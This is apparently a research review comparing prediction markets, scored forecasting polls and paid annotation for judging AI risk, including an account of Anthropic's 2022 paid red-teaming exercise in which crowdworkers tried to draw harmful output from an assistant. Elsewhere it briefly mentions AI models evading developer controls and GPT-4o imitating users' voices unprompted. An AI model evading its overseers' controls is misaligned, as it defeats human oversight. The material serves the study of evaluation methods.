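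Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects may have cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to do research. But it also lets rich traders move prices without being good forecasters, whereas play-money traders get rich mainly by forecasting well. Some NewsFutures traders had multiplied their starting allowance of play money by up to 20,000.

The advantage of real money may not have shown up in football because newspapers and bookmakers had already done much of the research. Judging whether an AI model can evade its developer's controls might take weeks of work that nobody has done. Play money can also encourage gambling when traders compete for places on a leaderboard, as Witkowski and colleagues note.

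### Markets against scored polls

A tournament can ask people for probabilities and combine the answers with a formula, instead of letting them trade. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and colleagues tested the two methods on 261 geopolitical events over two seasons of IARPA's tournament. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to give probabilities, either alone or in teams. They ranked traders by earnings and the others by Brier score. Berger (2017) explains in *Scientists show prediction polls can outdo prediction markets* that teams had up to 15 members and that the comparison left out superforecasters.

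In both seasons, the market was more accurate than a simple average of the polls. The team polls beat the market only when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the result for systematic over- or underconfidence. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov wrote that polls reduced error by 10 to 20 percent. He added that the experiment couldn't show how a market with thousands of traders and large sums of real money would have done.

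Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, show how much each adjustment contributed. In a later season, 535 traders had to state their own probability before every order, on 113 questions such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal. The researchers had chosen their formula using data from an earlier year. They counted the error on both "yes" and "no", so these Brier scores run from 0 to 2, and a constant forecast of 50 percent gets 0.5:

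| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Newest 20 percent of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| Also giving accurate people more weight | 0.217 |
| Also moving the result towards 0 or 100 percent | 0.210 |
| Average of the price and the adjusted beliefs | 0.210 |

Chance could explain the difference in accuracy between the market price and the adjusted beliefs. The average of the two was reliably more accurate than the price alone, so the traders knew things that the price didn't reflect. However, they could see the price when they stated their beliefs, so this experiment doesn't show that an organiser could do without the market. The 2017 experiment is better evidence that an organiser could, because its poll forecasters weren't trading.

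The polls' advantage also depended on timing. In the first half of a question's life, the adjusted beliefs scored 0.232 and the price 0.271. In the second half, the price did slightly better, scoring 0.185 against 0.191. Atanasov and colleagues likewise found that polls had their biggest advantage at the start of long questions.

This is encouraging for an organiser with questions about AI in two or three years' time, but less so for questions about extinction. To use track records, the organiser needs people who have already answered about 20 settled questions, and success on those may not carry over to long-range risk. The last adjustment in the table could do real harm. Dana and colleagues replaced an average forecast *p* with

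*p*² / [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²],

which turns 70 percent into 84 percent and 10 percent into 1.2 percent. That improved forecasts of political events over a few months, but nobody has shown that a crowd's 10 percent estimate of an AI catastrophe should be cut to 1.2 percent.

Newer comparisons have had mixed results. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared superforecasters with Polymarket, a large real-money exchange, on 25 interest rate decisions by central banks. The superforecasters were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.102 to Polymarket's 0.126. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, the company that sells the superforecasters' predictions. The study also compared a selected group with an open crowd, so it can't show whether the difference came from polling or from the choice of people.

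Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, used data supplied by Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. In the last month of the 2024 presidential race, four markets without tight limits on stakes had Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185 on the usual 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. Three statistical models based on opinion polls scored 0.241 to 0.252. But this was a single event, and a constant forecast giving Donald Trump a 57 to 59 percent chance would have matched the markets' scores. The models had him at about 50 percent. Kalshi also did better in the seven closest states, though those results were closely related.

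Kalshi did worse where little money was at stake. On 24 House of Representatives races, which together attracted less than $250,000, it scored 0.241 and the model from the website FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192. Many markets on specialised AI questions are likely to be small, so these races may be a better guide to them than the presidential one.

More money doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the same election cycle. By its measure, Kalshi's markets were right 78 percent of the time and Polymarket's 67 percent, although Polymarket had far more trading. PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, beat both. Crane and Strumpf found the opposite order for the presidential race, with PredictIt scoring 0.219. The two analyses cover different questions and measure accuracy differently, so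 the effect of capping stakes on accuracy remains unsettled.

### Contracts on distant catastrophes

A market on human extinction fails because traders can collect only if humanity survives, and a Brier payment with the same condition fails for the same reason. To a trader, a "no" contract is as good as a certain dollar and a "yes" contract is worth nothing, whatever she believes about the risk. Chen and Pennock point to peer prediction for such questions instead.

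Markets also struggle with distant disasters that would leave people alive to collect. Suppose a trader thinks a ten-year contract on an AI disaster is overpriced at 5 cents. She can buy "no" for 95 cents and receive $1 after ten years, a return of

(1/0.95)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.5 percent a year.

If her bank pays 4 percent, the same 95 cents would grow to about $1.41, so she has no reason to correct the price even if she is certain the disaster won't happen.

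Suppose instead that she believes the risk is 5 percent. A dollar in ten years is worth about 68 cents to her today, so she will buy "yes" only below 3.4 cents and "no" only below 64 cents. If the two prices add up to a dollar, she won't trade while "yes" costs between 3.4 and 36 cents. So a price of 20 cents may persist even if everyone watching the market believes the risk is 5 percent. An exchange could close most of this gap by paying a normal rate of interest on traders' stakes.

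Locked-up money doesn't fully explain why prices are less accurate far from a deadline. Dana and colleagues looked for its effects on questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. They found that stated beliefs were more accurate than prices early on, mainly because they better separated events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The interest traders lose should matter far more on questions that stay open for ten years.

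A disaster could also change the value of money. Suppose a trader believes the risk is 10 percent, but a dollar would be worth only half as much to her afterwards. Even without any delay, the highest price she should pay for "yes" is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3 cents.

If she would need the money twice as badly after the disaster, she should pay up to about 18 cents. Observers who see only the price can't tell whether it reflects her view of the risk or her need for money.

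Traders can sell before the deadline, but their profit then depends on what later traders will pay. The market therefore starts to reward them for predicting one another, as reciprocal scoring does.

Organisers can instead offer contracts on nearer events and on how those events are connected. Under the logarithmic version of Hanson's rule, someone can bet that a serious AI accident will happen in 2028 if a certain model comes out in 2027, without changing the market's estimate of the chance that the model will come out. Hanson proves that no other version allows this when there are three or more possible outcomes. Such bets could show which near-term events traders consider dangerous, but they still can't pay anyone for being right about extinction.

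### Long questions on play-money sites

Play money removes some of these obstacles. On Manifold, where users trade in a currency called Mana, a trader who holds a ten-year position with Mana she already has gives up no bank interest, though she can't use that Mana in other markets. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes what motivated the site's roughly 10,000 active users at the time of its experiment. Traders could convert Mana into donations to charity, the site ranked them by monthly earnings, and each could see charts of their own accuracy. None of these rewards would survive human extinction, and a monthly ranking favours bets that pay off soon.

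A long bet also depends on the site keeping its promises. In April 2024, Manifold announced that it would cut the charitable value of Mana by a factor of ten. It gave users a week to donate at the old rate and later extended the deadline. The number of donations to the most popular charity rose more than a hundredfold that week, so the financial reward mattered to them. Anyone with $100 worth of Mana in a market due to end in 2034 would have been left with $10 worth unless they sold in time.

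Users create and resolve most Manifold markets, so a question about the 2030s also depends on its creator, or someone else, still being there to resolve it. Because the rewards are so distant and uncertain, a trader loses little by betting on a favourite opinion. The price may then work more like an unscored poll in which enthusiasts' opinions count for more.

### Pushing a price

Some people may trade to change a price rather than to profit. A company that wanted its AI to look safe could sell contracts on an accident, and a campaigner who wanted to raise alarm could buy them. In theory, other traders can profit by correcting the price. Dana and colleagues cite laboratory work by Hanson and colleagues in which manipulation usually failed and could make prices more informative, because it gave other traders more to win.

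Rasooly and Rozzi tested whether they could manipulate prices in 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they raised the price by five percentage points in a random third of the markets, lowered it by five in another third and left the rest alone. The ten-point gap between the first two groups shrank to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders or more activity, and in those where Metaculus had a second estimate for the same question.

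Other traders may have believed that the bets reflected real information. A follow-up using a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave similar results. But Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 Mana, or about $2, to move by five points. Their results therefore show how fragile small markets are, but provide little evidence about markets with millions of dollars at stake. They also left out questions that would not be settled by the end of 2025, partly because they thought these might be easier to manipulate.

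Under the logarithmic rule, traders may earn too little to bother correcting a risk estimate that is too low. If the true chance of an accident is 10 percent and someone pushes the price down to 5 percent, the manipulator can expect to lose $2.1 when *b* is $100, and whoever restores the price can expect to earn the same amount. When *b* is $10,000, both amounts rise to about $207, which makes manipulation more expensive and correction more profitable.

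A manipulator would need many accounts to move the median of 1,000 tournament forecasts, but one trader willing to lose a few dollars may be able to move the price in a small market.

Observers can also mistake a confident trader for a manipulator. Crane and Strumpf recount that in 2024 the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested manipulation was probably behind Polymarket's high price for Trump. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

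### Betting on what you control or know

A trader who can influence an event may bet on it and then bring it about. In Chen and Pennock's example, a programmer buys contracts on when software will be finished and then works faster or slower so that they pay out.

Suppose an AI engineer would lose a $5,000 bonus if a launch were late, and contracts that pay $1 each if it is late cost 20 cents. With 1,000 contracts, she would receive $1,000 from a delay, so she would still be better off finishing on time. With 10,000, she would receive $10,000 and would gain by causing a delay. PredictIt's $850 limit would let her buy only 4,250 contracts, too few to outweigh the bonus. A limit on stakes can therefore protect the outcome from manipulation, whatever its effect on accuracy.

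Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of two employees who work on a project and bet on whether it will succeed. If what they gain or lose by working hard is within a certain range, the market changes neither their effort nor the honesty of their trades. If they neither gain nor lose anything by working hard, the market can distort both. Organisers can design payments that never reward sabotage, but Chen and Pennock report that the worst-case cost grows in proportion to the number of traders.

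The same worry helped end the Policy Analysis Market, a US government project on events in the Middle East. Critics feared that terrorists might profit from attacks or trade to mislead the authorities, and the government cancelled the project in 2003. Rasooly and Rozzi note that the market would not have let people bet on where or when an attack would happen. A contract on whether an AI company will suspend a model after a safety incident would raise the problem more directly, because one person might be able to cause the incident. A tournament question carries the same risk, but the prize limits what anyone can gain, whereas a trader can increase the possible gain by buying more contracts.

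Inside knowledge creates a different conflict. An employee who knows that her company will release a model on Tuesday can buy 1,000 contracts at 30 cents and make $700. Her trades make the price more accurate, but they may reveal the company's plans, and her profit comes from traders who didn't know. If those traders leave, the market loses what they know about other questions.

Chen and Pennock describe research showing that on an exchange that matches buyers and sellers, someone with exclusive information earns more by trading on it gradually rather than all at once. If the information is about a dangerous fault, the delay could matter more than the final accuracy of the price. Banning employees from trading protects outsiders but excludes the people who know most, and an exchange can enforce a ban only if it can identify its users. A company can instead run a market for its own staff,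 but they are also the people best able to change the outcome.

### Whose views, and for what reasons?

Markets and forecasting games differ in what they reward and what they leave behind for a reader:

| | Prediction market | Forecasting tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Strong close to the deadline and with many active traders | Can match or beat a market after weighting and adjustment; better early on |
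| Diversity of reasons | A price alone gives none; comments are optional | Organisers can require a written reason with every forecast |
| Slant | Bluffing, manipulation and outside interests | Exaggeration for top prizes; copying under some scores |

In Rasooly and Rozzi's sample, the average market had 27 traders but only 3.5 comments. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which asked for reasons, received nearly as many reasons as forecasts. But unlike contestants, a trader who has bought a contract gains if her evidence persuades others and the price rises. She may therefore publish that evidence, though she will naturally leave out the evidence on the other side.

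A few people also do most of the trading. Among Dana and colleagues' 535 traders, the ten most active placed a third of the orders. On Kalshi in 2024, people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of the money, and 86 percent of all election traders were men. Crane and Strumpf argue that this did not bias the price, because the most active traders' bets did not follow the politics of where they lived. People who traded only once put 73 percent of their money on Kamala Harris and had the worst returns.

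This defence may not extend to AI catastrophe. In Crane and Strumpf's model, a price is biased only if the traders are unrepresentative and their beliefs depend on the group they belong to, both weighted by money. Suppose half the public puts a risk at 20 percent and half at 2 percent, but the first group supplies 80 percent of the money. If the price is the average belief weighted by money, it will be 16.4 percent, while the public average is 11 percent. People who let their politics guide their bets on an election soon lose money to those who don't, but in a market on 2100 neither group will lose money that way for decades. An informal survey also suggests that many Manifold users are interested in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common.

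An organiser can keep the market and still collect probabilities and reasons by asking traders for both before each order. In Dana and colleagues' simulations, using stated beliefs for only the first 30 days of each question gave roughly half the improvement of using them throughout. The extra questions take little effort, and they collect opinions early on, when prices are least reliable.

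## Paid annotation compared with games

In paid annotation, people label, rate or write data for a wage or a piece rate. An employer can assign them dull tasks, whereas a contest organiser has to hope that someone chooses those tasks. Most of the pay experiments below used everyday tasks such as proofreading. The main evidence about harmful AI behaviour comes from a 2022 exercise in which everyone was paid, so we can't tell from it what a game would have produced.

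### What each way of paying rewards

Workers paid by the hour have no reason to rush and may earn more by working slowly. A piece rate rewards speed, and a bonus for validated work rewards whatever the validator accepts.

Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, compared an hourly wage with two piece rates. They borrowed a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers study graphs of a star's brightness and mark dips that may reveal a planet. The researchers hired 356 people on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three pay schemes, none of which depended on accuracy. Some graphs contained artificial dips, so the researchers knew the right answers:

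| Pay | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Share of marks that were right | Share of dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97 cents per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| 3.31 cents per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| None (volunteers) | About 50 | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% |

People paid per mark made about 40 percent more marks than people paid by the minute, and more of their marks were wrong. Mao and colleagues had predicted that people paid per mark might honestly "see" more dips. Red-teamers paid for each failure they report may have the same bias.

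Paying by the minute produced the most accurate work, but each graph cost 4.6 cents, compared with 3.3 cents under pay per graph. Each dip found therefore cost about 28 percent more, though the organiser had fewer false alarms to check.

The volunteers were about as accurate as the paid workers. But they had chosen the hobby themselves and used a different interface, so we can't tell from the table how they would have performed if paid.

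### When more money buys better work

In 2009, Mason and Watts paid people to put jumbled traffic-camera pictures back in order. According to The Penn Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*, they used three pay levels and promised a bonus for accuracy. Better-paid people did more work, but it was no more accurate. Mason and Watts suggest that a higher rate raised people's idea of what their work was worth, so it motivated them no more than a lower one. The method of payment mattered more than the rate, and people worked harder when they were paid only for finishing a whole bundle of tasks than when they were paid for each task.

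Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 financial and social incentives in 2011 and found that most made little difference. Mao and colleagues report that the two successful schemes tied workers' pay to other workers' answers. One penalised workers for disagreeing. This may suit questions with a right answer, but it would discourage minority views about harm. Adversarial Nibbler similarly gave players few points for stereotypes that its raters didn't recognise.

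*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) helps explain why earlier results conflicted. The researchers asked 1,000 people to find 20 spelling mistakes in an article for 50 cents. Some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75 percent of the mistakes that other workers found, some received the extra dollar regardless of performance, and the rest got no bonus. Both bonuses led people to find about 1.3 more mistakes on average than people with no bonus. But average pay was $0.97 with the conditional bonus, compared with $1.50 with the unconditional one, so each extra mistake cost about 36 cents with the conditional bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional one.

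The size of the bonus mattered too. A five-cent bonus made little difference, which may explain Shaw's results, since that study offered three-cent bonuses on top of a base payment of 30 cents. The target also had to seem achievable. Workers who had to find every mistake that others found to earn the bonus did not reliably do better than workers who were offered no bonus.

Ho and colleagues then tested bonuses on other tasks:

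| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | Yes | More mistakes found |
| Spotting differences between pictures | Yes | More correct answers |
| Copying out handwriting | No | Little or none; accuracy was already 95 percent |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No | None, although accuracy was only 75 percent |

They conclude that a bonus helps only where extra effort improves the work, and recommend a small trial with fixed pay to see whether it does. A red-teaming organiser could check whether testers who take longer find more valid failures. Extra effort probably helps testers find rare failures, but judging whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous depends more on knowledge, which a bonus can't supply.

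Clear instructions can add to the effect of a bonus. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports an experiment in which 307 people labelled images for £4.50, some with a £3 bonus for accuracy. The group with both clear rules and the bonus was the most accurate, at 86.7 percent.

### Paying for opinions, and workers who use AI

A bonus for accuracy requires a right answer. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* points out that the studies in which pay improved work had objective ways to check that work. An employer has no such check when an annotator chooses the better of two chatbot answers.

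*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying annotators a base wage plus a bonus for doing well on hidden test questions. One of the paper's models treats a careless annotator as someone who answers some questions sincerely and guesses the rest. If attentive people give the expected answer to a test question 95 percent of the time, someone who guesses on half the questions will give it 72.5 percent of the time. If the bonus requires 17 expected answers out of 20, the attentive annotator has a 98 percent chance of earning it and the careless one has a 16 percent chance. But if attentive people gave the expected answer only 60 percent of the time, the two annotators would average 60 and 55 percent, and it would be hard to tell them apart with 20 questions.

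Test questions should therefore have nearly certain answers and look like the other questions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 study of annotation with AI assistance, similarly tested workers on passages whose labels earlier annotators had strongly agreed on. But if every test question has an obvious answer, annotators can still guess on the difficult questions, where the employer most needs their judgment.

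Longer tests only slowly reduce the employer's loss from being unable to observe effort, because annotators can adjust their effort to the test. Liu and colleagues show that this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of test questions. Raising *n* from 100 to 400 would cut the loss by only a little more than half.

Another approach is to check whether annotators agree with themselves, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *How Humans Help LLMs*. People with unusual opinions could then still earn the bonus, but so could someone who always chose the longer answer without reading either.

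These checks may also miss annotators who use AI to do the task. If a one-minute task pays 20 cents, an annotator earns $12 an hour. If AI cuts the time to 15 seconds, she can earn $48 an hour. An hourly wage removes the reward for speed, though she could still let the AI work while she does something else. Players competing for a place on a leaderboard face a similar temptation. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) describes easy access to language models as a new challenge for studies that collect written answers.

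An annotator who secretly uses AI may appear more reliable than one who does not. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) asked 165 people in the US to classify 20 texts each. These participants agreed with human coders from other rounds less than language models did. For routine classification, an employer could use the model directly and save the wage. But in a study of what people find harmful, secret AI use would replace the opinions the employer was paying for.

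### Anthropic's paid red team

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Anthropic gives one of the most detailed accounts of paid red-teaming (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The company hired 324 people in the US, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a website for freelancers. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could complete at least two sets an hour, while those on Upwork earned $20 an hour.

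The workers chose their own topics and tried to make an AI assistant say harmful things. At each turn, the assistant gave two answers and the worker chose the more harmful one. Workers then rated their own success from 0 to 4. Anthropic did not define "harmful" because it wanted to collect the workers' own judgments.

In "Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms", paid crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from a model, but about 50 people accounted for some 80 percent of them. Roughly 15 percent of contributors produced most of the material, as in the game used to build CommonsenseQA 2.0, so this concentration isn't peculiar to games.

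Some workers reused one sentence with a few words changed. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the incentive on Mechanical Turk to finish as many tasks as possible. Paying workers per task thus encouraged the same kind of repetition as contest prizes based on the number of successes.

Workers considered about 35 percent of their attempts successful, but other people often disagreed. Three paid reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, and they also disagreed among themselves about which attempts had succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Among the reviewers and the original worker, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Among the reviewers alone, kappa for success or failure was 0.55.

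The workers also missed some kinds of failure. Nobody tested whether the models would write harmful code, although the models had been trained on code. Anthropic's staff found successful approaches that did not appear in the workers' data. Workers sometimes asked about weapons or drugs, and the company did not know whether they had the expertise to judge the answers.

### Hiring experts

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI chooses outside experts to fill such gaps. The company prioritised fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity for its language model GPT-4, and gave more attention to misinformation and bias for its image generator DALL-E 3. Scientists also examined whether the o1 models could help develop biological experiments.

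Experts can find problems that nobody has listed. People testing GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. But OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, and they later decide whether the behavior found violates an existing policy, requires a new one or requires no change.

Ahmad and colleagues describe this kind of testing as expensive and slow, and warn that experts with early access to a model may gain an unfair advantage in research or business. They don't give pay rates or the number of valid findings, so we can't compare the cost with that of a contest.

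Annotators and testers can disagree about harm even when the testers are experts. In Singapore's 2024 challenge, where experts competed for points, annotators rejected about 40 percent of the answers the experts flagged.

### Cost per usable item

The table divides the money that participants received by what they produced:

| Exercise | Payments | Results | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | At least $60,000 in wages | 38,961 attempts, about 35 percent successful by the workers' own ratings | $1.54 per attempt, or $4.40 per success |
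| DEF CON, 2023 | $13,500 in prizes for the top three | 2,702 submissions that judges accepted | $5.00 per accepted submission |
| AI agent contest, 2025 | $171,800 in prizes | About 62,000 successes, mostly by automatic judging | $2.77 per success |

These figures don't show that one method is cheaper, because each exercise tested different systems and defined success differently. They also leave out most of the costs. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineers and computing raised the total at least tenfold, which would mean more than $15 per attempt. Contests also need staff, judges and computing.

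Contests also save money by leaving most participants unpaid. If each of the 2,244 people at DEF CON used one full 50-minute session, they worked for 1,870 hours. At $15 an hour, their wages would have been about $28,000, roughly twice the value of the prizes.

Talmor and colleagues report that questions for CommonsenseQA 2.0, which were collected through a game, cost $0.17 each, compared with $0.33 for an earlier version without a game. Players also earned money in the game, so these figures don't compare unpaid play with paid annotation.

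The $0.17 may also be the cost per question written rather than per question kept. In an average session, players wrote 32.3 questions, beat the AI with 12.2 of them and validated 26.2 others. If they used both suggested phrases, the points were worth about 12 cents per question written, before deductions and any marketplace fees. If $0.17 is the cost per kept question, each question written cost less than two cents, which is hard to reconcile with those payments. If it is the cost per question written, each of the 14,343 kept questions cost about $1.71. The game may still have been good value, but the published figures don't show by how much.

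### Dull tasks, distressing tasks and welfare

Wages make it easier to cover tasks that few people would choose for fun. At DEF CON in 2023, the credit card task drew about 12 times as many conversations as the least popular task. An employer could have assigned equal hours to each.

Assigning distressing work can harm workers, so Anthropic told its red-teamers to stay within their own tolerance for risk and let them avoid any topic. In the sample that reviewers labelled, self-harm, terrorism and child abuse were among the less common topics. Workers may have avoided these topics or thought of others first. Either way, an employer who lets workers choose their topics gives up some of the coverage it could get by paying them to work on assigned ones.

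Reviewers had less choice over what they read than the people who wrote the conversations. Anthropic gave the reviewing to a small group from Upwork, showed them a preview of each conversation so they could skip it, and set up a channel where they could talk to one another and to staff. It paid them by the hour, at a rate of at least $20, following advice that quotas add to the stress of reading harmful material.

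In a survey, reviewers rated how upset they felt at 0.31 on average and how attentive they felt at 1.73, on a scale from 0 to 4. These scores are encouraging, but the 49 responses came from only 15 people, answering was optional, and anyone who found the work unbearable could have left before the survey.

Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of fair pay, one based on what people produce and the other on the time they spend, and note that some crowdworkers depend on this income. A contest that gives all its money to three winners meets neither standard for anyone who worked for hours and won nothing. This matters more if participants needed the money than if they took part for enjoyment.

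### Obedience or enthusiasm?

Wages may lead people to adopt the client's definition of harm. Suppose a client pays $2 for each accepted report, and a worker thinks the client is 95 percent likely to accept an obvious insult and 40 percent likely to accept a subtle stereotype. If both take the same time to report, she can expect to earn more from the insult, which would pay $1.90 on average, than from the stereotype, which would pay $0.80. On Mechanical Turk, a rejection also lowers her approval rating, which clients use to decide whom to hire.

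Workers seem to respond to this risk even when the client sets no explicit standard. Ho and colleagues told some proofreaders who were not offered a bonus that they were guaranteed their basic pay if they found a single mistake. They found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without the guarantee, presumably because they no longer feared rejection. In the planet experiment, many people stopped early because they were unsure whether their work was good enough.

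An employer can pay people without pressing them to agree with it. Anthropic paid workers for completed conversations, whether or not the conversations succeeded, and let the workers decide what was harmful. This gave them a reason to work quickly but little financial reason to prefer one kind of harm to another.

Contest participants don't depend on an employer, but contests attract people who enjoy the activity or want the prize. Contest judges can also impose a definition of harm as strictly as any client. Paying people doesn't guarantee a representative group either. Of the 115 Anthropic workers who completed a survey about themselves, none was under 25, and about two thirds had a degree, compared with a third of the US public. But an employer can recruit the missing groups and pay them to stay, while contest organisers can advertise to them but have less control over who takes part.

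Which problem matters more depends on the organiser's purpose. Measuring how often a model breaks a known rule requires people who apply that rule consistently, and clear instructions with a bonus should help. An organiser looking for harms the rule doesn't cover should pay people for their time, invite people with different experiences and keep the reports they disagree on.

### A fair comparison

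A randomised trial would have to separate a game's effect on how people behave from its effect on who takes part. To measure the effect on behaviour, an organiser could recruit one pool of participants and give everyone the same hourly wage, AI models, tasks, instructions and time. A random half would also see points and a leaderboard. Judges would not know which half a report came from, and the analysis would include everyone assigned to each half.

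To compare payment methods, the organiser would also have to match hourly earnings across them, which is difficult. In a pilot study, Mao and colleagues set three rates that would each have paid $4.80 an hour if workers behaved like the volunteers. Workers paid per mark earned almost $11 an hour, and some workers compared their pay on online forums. The researchers had to lower the piece rates and ask workers not to discuss the task.

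The organiser would have to randomise the invitations to learn who takes part. Ho and colleagues paid people five cents to join a list for future jobs, then randomly chose which job each person could see. A red-teaming organiser could use a similar list, inviting half the people to a prize contest and offering the other half paid work, with the same total budget. Comparing everyone invited, including those who declined, would show whether the contest or paid work yielded more valid failures, more kinds of failure and a broader group of testers.
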